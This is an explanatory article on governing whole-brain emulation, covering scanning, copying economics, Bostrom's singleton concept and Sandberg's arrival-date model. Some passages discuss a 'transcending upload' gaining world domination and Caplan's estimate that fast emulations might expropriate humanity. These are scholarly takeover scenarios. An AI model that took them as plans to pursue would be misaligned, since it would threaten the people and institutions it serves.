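# Governing whole-brain emulation before and without a single world power

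## What brain emulation and a singleton are

Whole-brain emulation is a possible future technology for running a particular brain as software. Engineers would scan the brain in fine detail, build a computer model from the scan and run the model, which would behave as the original brain would. Older texts use "uploading" for the process and "upload" or "em" for the resulting program; the usual word now is "emulation". Nobody has emulated a human brain. Mapping every synapse in one (the junctions through which nerve cells signal to each other) is far beyond present technical and economic means, according to the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy*.

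Brain emulation poses a problem for government because anyone who had a program able to do a person's work could copy it like any other file. A workforce or an army could then grow as fast as its owner could buy computers, but existing laws assume that people take two decades to grow up. Much of the debate is about whether a single world power, or "singleton", could control copying, and what can be done if none does.

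### From a brain to a running program

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divides the task into three capabilities: scanning a brain, interpreting the scan to build a software model, and running that model.

Scanning produces a stored record of one brain's structure. In today's standard method, technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph each section under an electron microscope. This destroys the brain, so they do it after death. The experts at Sandberg and Bostrom's 2007 workshop broadly agreed that a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres would be fine enough, since the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across.

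Interpretation turns the pictures into a database of the brain's components, with the numerical settings needed to run a mathematical model of its nerve cells on a computer. Software corrects distortions in the pictures, follows each nerve cell from section to section, finds the synapses, sorts the cells into types and estimates how each part responds to signals.

Computers run the model by repeatedly updating the state of every component. The model also needs a body, because a brain receives input from its senses and acts through muscles. The body may be simulated in a virtual environment or may be a robot.

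Researchers have since put another task ahead of these, which is to record the living brain's activity. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) want these recordings as well as a wiring diagram, because the diagram doesn't show how strongly and how fast each cell responds. They doubt that anyone will record every cell in a large brain in the foreseeable future. They propose to learn how structure relates to function in worms, fish and flies, where scientists can measure both, and to apply what they learn to mammals.

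Whole-brain emulation depends on two assumptions. The more technical one, which Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, is that at some level of detail above single atoms, finer events stop making a functional difference to coarser ones. Computers have this property, since a programmer can reproduce a machine's logic without modelling the currents in its circuits. If brains lack it at every workable scale, whole-brain emulation is infeasible.

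The other assumption, which matters more for politics, is that emulating a brain should not require an explanation of intelligence. The builders need a complete list of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts change, and they could have both without knowing why the whole brain thinks. Sandberg and Bostrom add the qualification that somebody must understand enough to tell which data are relevant and to test the result. Even so, a laboratory could run a working human mind without knowing how to redesign it.

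### How an emulation differs from other AI

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator is a program that reproduces the inner workings of another machine. Sandberg and Bostrom give a strict version of the idea. Let a system have a state x(t), inputs I and outputs O(t), with

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)).

Here f is the rule that takes the system from one state to the next, and g is the rule that turns a state into visible behaviour. A second system, with rules F and G, simulates the first if it produces the same behaviour, within a tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first only if F is the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so no model could track one exactly for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore accept a weaker standard, under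 which an emulation succeeds if it stays within the range of what the original might have done under the same noise.

A language model trained on somebody's diary is not an emulation of that person, because a diary holds too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues use this case to show why the distinction matters. The model would pick up the diarist's style and opinions, and might pass for the diarist on familiar subjects. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

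Programmers who build AI from scratch either write its rules themselves or let training find them, as with modern language models. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, describes how these models begin with random settings, which an algorithm adjusts whenever the model's predictions miss the original text. Training does not require a scan of anyone's brain. An emulation, by contrast, would begin with one adult's skills, memories and character, and its builders could obtain it only from a scan of that person. Controlling scans might therefore be a way to control emulations that has no counterpart for other AI.

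### What software status adds

Anything that can happen to software could happen to a person who became software, and copying is the most consequential change. Here, a copy is another emulation started from the same scan or saved state. It is identical at first and diverges as it has its own experiences. Sotala, in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, lists copyability and the transfer of skills among the advantages of digital minds over humans. The economist Robin Hanson gave Gizmodo the example of training one emulation as a good lawyer and then making a billion copies, all good lawyers. The report *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* calls this "copyable human capital".

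Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the images of a whole human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (2 to 2.8 billion terabytes), too much to smuggle out of a building. The model built from those images would be far smaller. Schons puts a digital nerve cell with its synapses at 1 to 100 kilobytes, so a model of all 86 billion or so nerve cells in a human brain would take between 86 and 8,600 terabytes. The lower figure would fit on a handful of large disks. These sizes are for today's simplified models, and a faithful emulation could need more, but the gap suggests that the finished model would be much easier to move, hide or steal than the raw scan.

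A computer can also store an emulation's complete state at any instant, and its operator can restart the emulation from that state as often as he likes. If an emulation spent a year learning a trade, every copy made from a state saved afterward would already know the trade. A saved state can also serve as a backup. LessWrong's *Whole Brain Emulation* mentions emulations that keep backups while they experiment with changes to their own minds, so that an emulation whose experiment fails loses only the time since the last save.

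An emulation's speed would depend on its hardware. Human brains all run at about the same rate, but Hanson expects operators to run emulations at many different speeds to suit different tasks. An emulation running at a hundred times human speed would experience about two years in a week, while legislatures and courts staffed by biological humans would still work at their current pace.

The operator can also pause or delete an emulation. Deleting one copy leaves the others running and the saved states intact, so a court that wanted to remove a dangerous emulation would have to find every stored file. These powers belong to whoever controls the computer, who may be neither the emulation nor the person scanned. An essay on digital people at Cold Takes identifies duplication and this control as the two features that would make such a future strange. It explains that people are used to programming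 whatever they want in software, which would now include a mind's surroundings and experiences.

### Behaviour and consciousness

Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about whether an emulation would be conscious. The philosopher David Chalmers, quoted in Scientific American, sees "no difference in principle between neurons and silicon" and so no reason why an uploaded brain could not be conscious. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Alan Jasanoff of MIT says that felt experience does not seem reducible to simpler processes in the way that digestion or disease is. His colleague Caitlin Lienkaemper allows that a detailed simulation might in principle be conscious, but she knows of no theory good enough to make a measurement of consciousness trustworthy. Asking the emulation would not help either because, as Hanson points out, it would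 argue for its own consciousness as well as the original person could, whether or not it was conscious.

The problem of governing emulations arises whether or not they have subjective experience. Sandberg and Bostrom rank the possible achievements of the field, from a list of brain parts up to an emulation that continues the original person's identity. Near the top they distinguish an emulation that can fill a social role, such as performing all the tasks of a normally human job, from one that has subjective experience. They argue that filling a social role needs no strong metaphysical assumption, whereas subjective experience requires that the same mental state can exist in different physical materials, which philosophers dispute. Ten thousand copies of a capable weapons engineer would alter the balance of power between two states even if none of them felt anything, and copied lawyers would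 lower the fees of human lawyers.

How the law should treat emulations is a separate question, and it depends partly on whether they are conscious. If they can feel, deleting or overworking them may be a grave wrong, and a government that controlled copying perfectly could still treat the copies cruelly.

### What counts as a singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with only one decision-making agency at the top level. He says this agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

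Bostrom describes the League of Nations and the United Nations as the most ambitious attempts so far at a limited world government, but neither qualifies as a singleton because neither could stop a great power from defying it. Even a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach, because they would be rivals it did not control.

A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship might be a singleton. A superintelligent machine would be one if no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom also mentions a "transcending upload", meaning an emulated person enhanced to superintelligence who achieves world domination. Brain emulation could therefore produce a singleton as well as need one to govern it.

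Bostrom's least familiar example of a singleton is a moral code, with no ruler, that requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough people have adopted the code and can detect and punish those who break it, outsiders do better by joining, and the code may spread to everyone. If it prescribes enough to coordinate behaviour across the world, Bostrom counts the code together with its adherents as a singleton.

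The concept of a singleton is wider than "world government", which Bostrom treats as one type among many. A singleton need not have ministries or a capital, or run daily life. It could contain a great variety of people and groups pursuing their own ends, as a liberal state does. A machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions so discreetly that its inhabitants hardly noticed it. All types of singleton can solve global coordination problems, in which every party would gain from common restraint but each would lose too much by holding back alone.

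### The case for one and the case against

Arms races are Bostrom's leading example of such a problem. They waste resources even when no war follows, and with powerful enough weapons they could end in extinction. Independent states cannot easily stop, since each has to fear that the others will continue. A singleton would avoid this problem because it has no peer to race against.

He also fears that selection could favor traits people don't value, because whatever copies itself fastest makes up a growing share of a population. A singleton could change which traits are favored. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, had already suggested that fast and cheap copying of emulations could again make Darwinian evolution of human values a powerful force in history.

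These arguments don't show that a singleton would use its control well. It can solve coordination problems almost by definition, since Bostrom grants it effective control from the start, but he says himself that singletons could be good, bad or neutral.

The absence of any rival able to resist is the source of both a singleton's benefit and its danger. When one state among many goes bad, others remain. Bostrom lists what happens next: rivals overtake the failing state or intervene in it, some of its people emigrate, foreign inventions spread into it, and the example of more flourishing societies encourages reformers. None of these corrections operates under a bad singleton, because nobody is left outside it, and the whole civilisation fails with it. A good singleton could partly substitute for them by keeping diverse societies within itself, but only if it chose to. Setting up a singleton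 by force while its opponents still had real power would carry serious risks of its own.

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. His main historical evidence is the long growth of political units from bands of hunter-gatherers through city-states to nations and international bodies. This is weak evidence for a forecast, and a forecast without a date is of little use to a government facing a new technology. If copies of emulations become cheap soon after the first one works, a singleton that forms a century later will have to deal with the effects copying has already had, and it is unclear whether any one power could act in time.

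Authorities can enforce a rule against unlicensed copying only on people whose computers and files they can find. It is unclear how well they could enforce it once many people had scans, software and suitable hardware, even under a government that nobody could challenge openly.

There may be no singleton. In a competitive (or "multipolar") world, which has several independent powers, each state could still regulate emulations on its own territory and bargain with the others. It is unclear how much they could achieve, since any state might gain by copying more emulations than its neighbours.

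## How cheap copying changes population, wages and wealth

Lawyers earn good money partly because they take years to train, so a firm that needs a hundred more must outbid other firms for them. If one good lawyer were an emulation, the firm could buy computers and run copies of her instead. In 1994 Hanson applied ordinary labour economics to this possibility and concluded that the number of emulations would explode, while their wages would fall towards the cost of running them. His argument assumes that emulation arrives before programmers can write software that does the same work, and that governments allow copying.

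### How copying drives down the wage

Hanson imagines an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't care either way whether there are more people like her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy. The original will keep her possessions, spouse and job, and the copy will start with only her memories and skills. Because the copy is already a trained adult, it can look for clients the same day.

The lawyer agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which Hanson says depends mainly on whether it could earn some minimum income. The copy needs no savings, because a lender can pay for its hardware and collect repayments from its wages. As long as lawyers earn more than the copy's minimum income plus repayments, the copy is glad to exist and the lender makes a profit, so both sides have a reason to make another copy.

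Each new copy of an emulated lawyer adds to the supply of lawyers and lowers the fee that clients pay. Copying stops only when another copy would earn the lowest wage that lawyer will accept. Even if most emulations refuse to copy themselves for so little, wages still fall, because clients can hire copies of someone who accepts. Hanson's argument requires only a few such people in each trade, enough that they can't conspire to keep their wages high. There would be more lawyers than ever, but many of the original ones would lose their jobs, and a large fraction of the profession would be copies of one lawyer.

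The same reasoning applies to trades in which no emulation has experience. If a trade pays enough to cover the cost of learning it, a lender can finance one emulation's training and recover the money from many copies, much as a software company recovers the cost of writing a program. Hanson acknowledges that early emulations without good bodies would threaten programmers' jobs sooner than janitors', that a family of near-identical minds might do badly at creative work, and that employers would need time to absorb new workers.

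To compete with emulations, biological workers would have to work for the same wages. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, points out that those wages could be lower than a human needs to live on. An emulation doesn't eat, so it might need less. The summary also quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who is more hopeful. He expects smart machines to keep complementing human workers, and the people who work best with machines to grow rich and hire others as coaches, companions and servants. He may be right about machines that do only part of a job, but an emulation of a good coach could do the whole job for any customer who doesn't insist on a biological human.

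### A worked example

The figures here are only an illustration, and nobody has measured them. Suppose that 1,000 workers in some trade earn $100,000 a year each, that an emulation's hardware costs $1,000 a year, and that the wage falls with the square root of the number of workers N:

wage = $100,000 × √(1,000 / N)

Suppose also that at least a few emulations will work for the bare cost of their hardware. Another copy then pays for itself as long as the wage is above $1,000. The wage falls to $1,000 when √(1,000 / N) is one hundredth, at N = 10 million. Each worker earns a hundredth of the old wage, but there are ten thousand times as many workers, so the trade's total wage bill has risen from $100 million to $10 billion.

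Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Case | Workers when copying stops | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware costs $1,000 a year, free copying | 10 million | $1,000 |
| Hardware costs $10,000 a year | 100,000 | $10,000 |
| Hardware costs $1,000, but the law allows only 100,000 workers | 100,000 | $10,000 |
| Hardware costs $1,000, but no emulation accepts less than $5,000 | 400,000 | $5,000 |

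Expensive hardware and a legal limit produce the same wage, but the money goes to different people. When hardware costs $10,000 a year, the whole wage pays for the computer. Under the legal limit, each emulation earns $9,000 a year more than it costs to run, and whoever holds the right to run it can claim that surplus. Anyone who ran an extra copy illegally would gain the same amount. The last case is fragile for a different reason, because one capable emulation willing to work for $1,000 would restart the copying.

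The final population depends heavily on how fast the wage falls as workers are added. If the wage were inversely proportional to the number of workers, copying would stop at 100,000 workers. If it were inversely proportional to the fourth root of that number, copying would continue to 100 billion. The wage would end at $1,000 in both cases, so Hanson's model is a much better guide to the wage under free copying than to the number of emulations.

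### Why a guaranteed income would run out

The economist Thomas Malthus argued around 1800 that population growth would keep workers poor. Incomes have risen in the two centuries since, but *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004) describes this as a temporary escape from the poverty Malthus predicted. Economies have grown faster than populations because human children take so long to mature and because most people don't want as many as they could have. Emulations would remove the first limit immediately, and selection among them would gradually weaken the second. Bostrom thinks their number could double in days or less.

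A government might try to protect emulations from poverty by promising each one a minimum income. Bostrom argues that this scheme would very quickly go bankrupt if the government also let emulations copy themselves freely. Suppose that there are 1,000 emulations, their number doubles every week, and each receives $1,000 a year. After 20 weeks there are about 1.05 billion, and the yearly cost has risen from $1 million to more than $1 trillion. Even an economy that doubled every month would have grown only about 24-fold in that time.

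A shortage of computers would slow the doubling, since an emulation can't run without one. But this would only postpone the bankruptcy if the population still grew faster than the economy. Colonising space wouldn't help for long either. Bostrom calculates that a civilisation expanding in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources roughly in proportion to the square of the elapsed time, and steady doubling eventually overtakes any such growth. The government could afford to keep the promise if it limited copying or if whoever made a copy had to provide for it.

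### Which emulations come to dominate

Small differences in emulations' willingness to copy themselves would have large effects. If one group doubles every week and another of equal size doubles every two weeks, after 20 weeks the faster group will outnumber the slower by about a thousand to one, even if no member of the slower group dies or changes its mind.

Hanson expects the faster-growing groups to consist of capable people who will work for low wages and who value life even when it is hard. Lenders would speed up this selection by seeking out such people, because they are the most likely to repay. A copy begins with all its original's convictions, whereas human parents can't count on passing on their values. Hanson therefore thinks it matters little that few productive people today would work for subsistence pay, since copies of those few could soon make up most of the population.

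People who copied themselves merely for company would multiply at first, but they would do less well over time because they would spend money on copies that didn't earn back their cost. Over many rounds of copying, Hanson expects selection to favour whatever gives a lineage the highest long-term financial return. Some leisure would survive if it made workers more productive.

Attitudes to deletion would change for the same reason. Suppose a copy costs $1,000 and has a one in ten chance of earning $20,000. If it fails, it runs out of money and its operator deletes it. On average the $1,000 returns $2,000, so a lineage that accepts such bets grows richer and can buy more copies, although nine in ten of these copies are deleted. Someone who regards each deletion as a death will refuse the bet. Hanson thinks others will regard deletion much as people regard a party they were too drunk to remember,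 and that these others will have more descendants.

### *The Age of Em*

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expanded the argument into a detailed picture of a whole society, assuming competitive markets and light regulation. He estimates that once 1,000 people have been scanned and engineers have found 1,000 useful small adjustments to emulated minds, almost all wages will be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. Most of the wages go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", his word for all the copies of one original human. Clan members are as exceptional as today's billionaires and Olympic champions, and perhaps work 12 hours of each day they experience.

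In this society, emulations copy themselves at the start of a workday, and these copies do most of the work before retiring or ending when the day is over. Scott Alexander, in *Book Review* (2016), illustrates the economics with an emulation that goes on holiday every day. Each morning the employer makes a thousand copies of it, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of holidays and starts work refreshed, yet 99.9 per cent of the employer's emulations are working at any moment. Emulations mainly lack time, but their lives need not be squalid, since they don't go hungry and can spend their leisure in luxurious virtual surroundings.

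In a passage that Anders Sandberg quotes in *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Hanson puts the chance of exactly this scenario at much less than one in a thousand. He expects his analysis to be useful in at least 30 per cent of futures that meet his assumptions, and in at least 10 per cent of all futures. Baum (2017), in *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, welcomes the use of social science on a subject usually left to physicists, computer scientists and philosophers, but isn't persuaded that the world Hanson describes would be good. A reviewer in the Washington Monthly doubts the method, because real markets move towards efficient arrangements only haltingly, and firms often resemble one another for reasons of politics or imitation.

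The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, argues in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that employers who can choose whom to copy will choose humble, uncomplaining people with hardly any personal life, not the workers Hanson describes. He also expects owners to hold emulations as slaves and motivate them with pain, which employers today avoid because free workers would quit. Hanson replies in *Caplan Debate Status* that slaves haven't been especially productive, and that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned must either expect decent treatment or die against their will.

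He also argues in the book that low wages remove most of the profit from slavery. In the worked example, this is true only at the end, when an emulation's wage just covers the cost of its computer. An owner would have to pay for the computer anyway, so withholding the wage would save nothing. While the wage is still near $100,000, the owner of an unpaid copy keeps about $99,000 a year. Owners would therefore be most tempted to enslave emulations at the beginning, before courts had decided whether emulations had rights.

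Alexander's main objection is that AI written from scratch would probably come first. He points out that Hanson estimated a wait of several centuries for such AI by relying on informal conversations with experts and setting aside published surveys of AI researchers. AI has since advanced far faster than that, and nobody has emulated a human brain, so the objection is stronger now than in 2016. Cheap AI would also lower the wage. If a program could do the work in the example for $500 a year, no emulation costing $1,000 could compete, and few would run. Sandberg still considers the central economic claim fairly robust, because he expects the economy to grow radically once owners can turn capital almost directly into labour, whether that labour comes from emulations or from other AI.

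### Bostrom's two bad outcomes

A population of cheerful workaholics might be temporary. Bostrom describes two ways continued competition could remove what makes life valuable, even if technology kept improving and no catastrophe occurred.

Bostrom calls one scenario the "mindless outsourcers". Engineers learn to separate emulated minds into modules and to connect modules taken from different people. An emulation can then buy arithmetic when it needs to do its accounts, hire a language module to put its thoughts into words and let an executive module manage its life. Emulations that do these things for themselves lose business to those that don't. Eventually the economy may consist of modules, alone or combined, none of them conscious, so that a rich and busy society contains nobody who benefits from it. Bostrom concedes that this might not work, because a mathematics module may function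 well only with the language module it developed alongside. Whole human-like minds would then remain the most efficient unit.

In "all work and no fun" the workers may stay conscious, but love, jokes, games, art and friendship become rare or disappear. People enjoy these things because enjoying them helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but Bostrom sees no guarantee that it will help an emulation earn money and pay for copies. He considers whether showing off might preserve them, since people dance and tell jokes partly to display abilities that are hard to fake. He doubts it, because emulations can reproduce without courtship, and an auditor who inspected a mind directly could certify its abilities more efficiently than a performance could.

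Bostrom offers both outcomes as possibilities, to show that evolution need not have good results. Alexander thinks something like them is likely, and describes how employers could bring it about. They could apply the equivalent of stimulant drugs to selected parts of an emulated brain without worrying about the body, suppress sexual desire, and control feelings of reward. If an adjustment damaged the mind, they could restore a saved state and try again.

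Hanson answers in *Alexander on Age of Em* that many apparently wasteful human habits are useful. Workers who take breaks produce more, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and love and sex can help people form and keep the relationships that careers often depend on. His examples come from biological workers, so they apply best to early emulations, whose minds would still be close to the human original. They are weaker evidence of which habits would survive long experimentation, and Hanson gives no long-term assurances. One reader replied that an emulation edited to do the same work with 10 per cent less processing power could take over a whole industry.

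### Who would grow richer

Falling wages don't make a society poorer if output rises. Hanson replies to those who fear emulation that total wealth would increase so much that almost everyone could gain, including people who could no longer earn a living.

In the worked example, suppose that employers pay each worker what the last worker hired adds to output. Under the square-root rule, half of output then goes to wages and half to the owners of the trade's land, buildings and firms. As the wage falls from $100,000 to $1,000, the owners' income rises from $100 million to $10 billion a year. A human worker whose shares in the trade had paid $1,000 a year would now receive $100,000 from them, and the increase would exactly offset the lost wages. The income of a worker without shares would fall from $100,000 to $1,000.

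For the gain to be widely shared, Hanson says, non-emulated people must hold a reasonable spread of assets, including shares in the firms that lend to emulations, and a large enough part of emulations' wages must go to repaying the loans. But he also says that most wealth before the transition consists of people's ability to work, which copying would devalue. He suggests that people could sell fractions of their future wages in exchange for shares in mutual funds, but admits that many might not do so and might later demand that politicians repair the mistake. In *Discover Your Inner Economist*, Cowen infers from Hanson's forecast that poverty would be widespread among those who own no capital. The market wouldn't spread the gains unaided, but a government could do so by taxing copies or giving citizens shares.

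Hanson and Caplan also disagree about how large the gains would be. Hanson assumes the economy would double every month, partly because today's factories could make their own mass in machines within one to three months, and partly because growth sped up greatly with farming and again with industry. Caplan calls this Hanson's "single craziest claim". He expects zoning laws, scarce natural resources and any task that emulations do badly to hold growth back, and he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the present growth rate. Hanson replies that somebody could have made the same objection before each earlier acceleration, but two past accelerations are weak evidence for a third. The fall in wages doesn't depend on monthly doubling, so if growth is slow, workers could still lose income while owners have a much smaller gain to share.

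Owners must also be able to keep their property. In Hanson's scenario, biological humans earn no wages, and their share of the world's wealth shrinks even as the total value of that share rises fast. He compares them to today's retirees, whom workers rarely rob, partly because doing so would threaten laws and financial institutions that the workers also rely on. Bostrom is less confident that owners would keep their property, because more productive groups might seize it outright or persuade governments to pass laws in those groups' favour.

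Caplan calculates that if fast emulations live through a hundred generations in one human year, and each generation has a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity, the chance over the year is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 40 per cent. The 0.5 per cent is a guess, and the calculation treats each generation's decision as independent of the last, whereas a long peace might strengthen the habit of respecting property. But it shows that a protection that seems secure for several human lifetimes could fail within a year or two if most of the population lived much faster. In *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*, Caplan quotes Hanson's reply that he had offered a "reasonable hope" and few guarantees.

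Caplan doesn't expect a revolt, because he thinks owners would copy only docile people. Docile emulations would be safer for whoever commanded them. But if a few firms or officials owned most of the copies, the rest of the public would have to rely on those owners' restraint.

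## How long the gap would be between the first emulation and cheap copies

If the first emulation needed a billion-dollar computer, only governments and the largest firms could run one, and everyone else would have to wait for cheaper computers. Legislators could use those years to decide who may copy an emulation and who owns its wages. If the same emulation ran on a $1,000 computer, anyone who obtained the file could start copying it the same day.

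The length of this gap depends on which comes last: enough computing power, a way to scan a brain, or enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. If computing power comes last, the first emulation starts as soon as the richest project can afford the hardware, and copies get cheaper over years as hardware prices fall. If scanning or neuroscience comes last, computers will have become cheaper in the meantime, and copies may be cheap from the start.

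### Sandberg's model

In 2014 Anders Sandberg estimated how likely each of these cases is, in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. A Monte Carlo model repeats one calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs, so that the spread of the answers reflects the uncertainty about the inputs. Sandberg made 100,000 runs. Each run produced three dates, and emulation arrived at the latest of them:

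arrival = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

The hardware date depended on three inputs: the level of detail an emulation needs, the project's computing budget, and the future price of computing. Sandberg drew the level of detail from a range centred on the detailed electrical behaviour of nerve cells. He drew the budget from between $1 million and $1 billion, with every tenfold step equally likely. For the price of computing, he fitted S-shaped curves to historical data, so that progress eventually levelled off. Even after he set aside the most extreme tenth of these curves, the computing power that a dollar buys in 2100 varied by a factor of more than 10³⁷.

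For the other two dates, Sandberg assumed that serious research would begin within the next 30 years. He treated scanning as an engineering project like mapping the human genome, and assumed it would take about ten years, with a standard deviation of ten. He gave neuroscience a standard deviation of 30 years because he thought nobody could tell what kind of problem it was until they had solved much of it. He also assumed that the problem can be solved.

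In the runs where emulation arrived, the median date was 2064. It arrived before 2053 in a quarter of these runs and after 2080 in another quarter, and before 2040 in only 2.4 per cent. Hardware was the last technology to be ready in 56 per cent of runs, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent.

Sandberg then repeated the exercise with an older set of computer prices, compiled by the economist William Nordhaus, and with an exponential curve that never levels off.

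| | Main data | Nordhaus data | Plain exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median arrival | 2064 | 2059 | 2115 |
| Middle half of arrivals | 2053–2080 | 2047–2074 | 2101–2129 |
| Hardware last | 56% | 32% | usually |
| Neuroscience last | 35% | 51% | seldom |
| Scanning last | 8% | 17% | seldom |
| Hardware never good enough | 20% | 51% | – |

Switching to the Nordhaus data moved the median by only five years, but it made neuroscience the most common obstacle instead of hardware. The exponential curve moved the predicted date of emulation back by half a century because it followed the slow long-run trend and missed the faster progress after 2000. The shares in the table are a poor basis for policy because a reasonable choice between two records of past prices can reverse them.

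Sandberg calls his model largely a combination of his own guesses and recommends taking its predictions "with a great deal of salt". It is also dated, since its main price data come from a paper published in 2006 and 12 of the 30 years in which he expected serious research to begin have passed. Its structure is still useful because it shows how the order of the ingredients determines the price of the first copies.

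### Overshoot and energy

Sandberg measured the price of running an emulation by "overshoot", the number of human-speed emulations that $1 million of hardware can run when emulation first works. If hardware is the last requirement to be met, the project's whole budget buys exactly one emulation. A budget of $1 billion then gives an overshoot of 0.001, and a budget of $1 million gives an overshoot of 1. All hardware-limited runs fall within this range.

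Overshoot has no such limit if scanning or neuroscience comes last. The densest half of Sandberg's results lay below 1,000, but the top quarter reached several billion and the top tenth reached 10¹⁶, or more than a million emulations for every person now alive. These extremes occurred when brains were simple to model and the breakthrough came after computers had become extremely powerful. Sandberg questions how seriously to take them. If each emulation used 20 watts, as a human brain does, 10¹⁶ of them would need slightly more power than all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. But even an overshoot of 1,000 would be enough to cause the fall in wages that Hanson describes. The owner of the hardware could also use some of the surplus to run fewer emulations much faster than human brains.

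The model leaves out the price of electricity, although Sandberg estimated energy use separately. In those estimates, most of the first emulations needed far more power than a biological brain, and some needed more than the world's electricity production. Energy would matter most in cases where emulation arrives early and hardware is the last requirement to be met. An emulation that drew one megawatt at ten cents per kilowatt-hour would cost about $880,000 a year to run, even if its computer were free. Its power supply might also help inspectors find it.

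If the neuroscience needed for emulation came last and came late, computers might by then be efficient enough to run an emulation on very little power. But Sandberg's efficiency curves begin to reach a physical limit after about 2050, because computers must spend a minimum amount of energy each time they erase a bit of information. Cooling a computer from room temperature to three degrees above absolute zero would lower that minimum only a hundredfold, and the cooling itself uses energy. Further progress would require computers that hardly ever erase information.

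### Working out the gap

Sandberg chose $1 million because he thought emulations would begin to compete with human workers at about that price. If the cost of hardware halves every h years, the gap between the first emulation and that price is

gap = h × log₂(price of the first emulation / $1 million)

A fall from $1 billion to $1 million is a factor of 1,000, or about ten halvings. If costs halve every two years, this takes 20 years.

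| First emulation costs | Overshoot | Halvings needed | Gap if costs halve every year | Every two years | Every four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.001 | 10 | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
| $32 million | 0.03 | 5 | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| $1 million | 1 | 0 | none | none | none |
| $1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | none | none | none |

A richer project would make the gap longer. If a government spent $100 billion on the first computer, it could have an emulation years before anyone with a smaller budget. The computer's price would then have to halve nearly 17 times to reach $1 million, which would take 33 years. During that time the government would have little competition.

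A $1 million computer that lasts five years costs $200,000 a year before electricity, so only copies of highly paid people could earn enough to cover their costs. The price of hardware would have to halve almost eight more times, which would take about 15 years, to reach the $1,000 a year in the earlier example of falling wages. Governments would see copying spread from the best-paid professions to lower-paid ones and could adjust their rules as it did.

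A slower emulation might also give warning before the first full-speed one. Sandberg notes that a slower emulation needs proportionally less computing power. If the scan and model were ready, a project could run a mind at a hundredth of human speed about 13 years before it could afford full speed. That emulation would take more than three months to live through one day, so it would be nearly useless as a worker, but it would prove that the method worked.

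The gap disappears when overshoot is high. A government that waited for the first emulation before drafting its laws might have 20 years to finish them or none, and it couldn't tell which without knowing what the builders still lacked.

### Where the science stands

The best recent survey of what emulation builders still lack, a 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues, compares progress in worms, fish, flies, mice and humans. Biologists have complete wiring diagrams, or connectomes, for the worm and the adult fruit fly. The fly's brain has about 140,000 nerve cells and 50 million synapses. Software traced most of its wiring, and people then spent 33 person-years correcting the software's mistakes, a job known as proofreading.

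Philip Shiu and colleagues turned that diagram into a computer model. Each model cell adds up the signals it receives, lets the total leak away, and fires when it crosses a threshold. The strength of a connection depends on its number of synapses, and the team adjusted only one number, which scales the strength of every connection in the brain. They used the model to predict how flies feed and groom their antennae, and 91 per cent of 164 predictions agreed with experiments. This is impressive for such a simple model, but its cells are silent until something stimulates them, and it leaves out most of the chemical signals that alter a fly's mood and appetite.

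A mouse brain has about 70 million nerve cells. The largest piece densely mapped so far is one cubic millimetre, about 0.2 per cent of the whole, and by early 2025 proofreaders had corrected only about 1,700 of its roughly 100,000 cells. A difficult cell takes about 40 hours to proofread, which costs $400 at $10 an hour. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that proofreading a whole mouse brain could cost more than $1 billion. They estimate that a comprehensive mouse programme would cost from $100 million into the billion-dollar range. A laboratory would need 40 to 50 electron microscopes to image the whole brain in five years, whereas current projects use two.

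These costs may fall quickly. The developers of PATHFINDER, an AI system, report that it makes proofreading 84 times faster on high-quality images. If this holds for a whole mouse brain, a $1 billion proofreading bill would shrink to about $12 million, and imaging would become the main expense. But the result comes from a preprint, and other groups have not yet shown that the method works as well on other data.

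Mapping a whole human brain is much further away. The largest mapped sample is again about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the brain, and its first release included 104 proofread cells. At current speeds, 30,000 electron microscopes would need ten years to photograph a whole human brain. Reconstruction now costs roughly $100 per cell in larval zebrafish, and at that rate the 86 billion cells of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. For a scan to cost $1 billion, the cost per cell would have to fall to about one cent.

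Computing looks closer. In 2023 Lu and colleagues tested whether computers could handle a network with 86 billion simple model cells and 47.8 trillion synapses. It ran on about 14,000 graphics chips, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. The network did not emulate any particular person, because the team had no human wiring diagram and estimated the connections between regions from brain scans far too coarse to show single cells.

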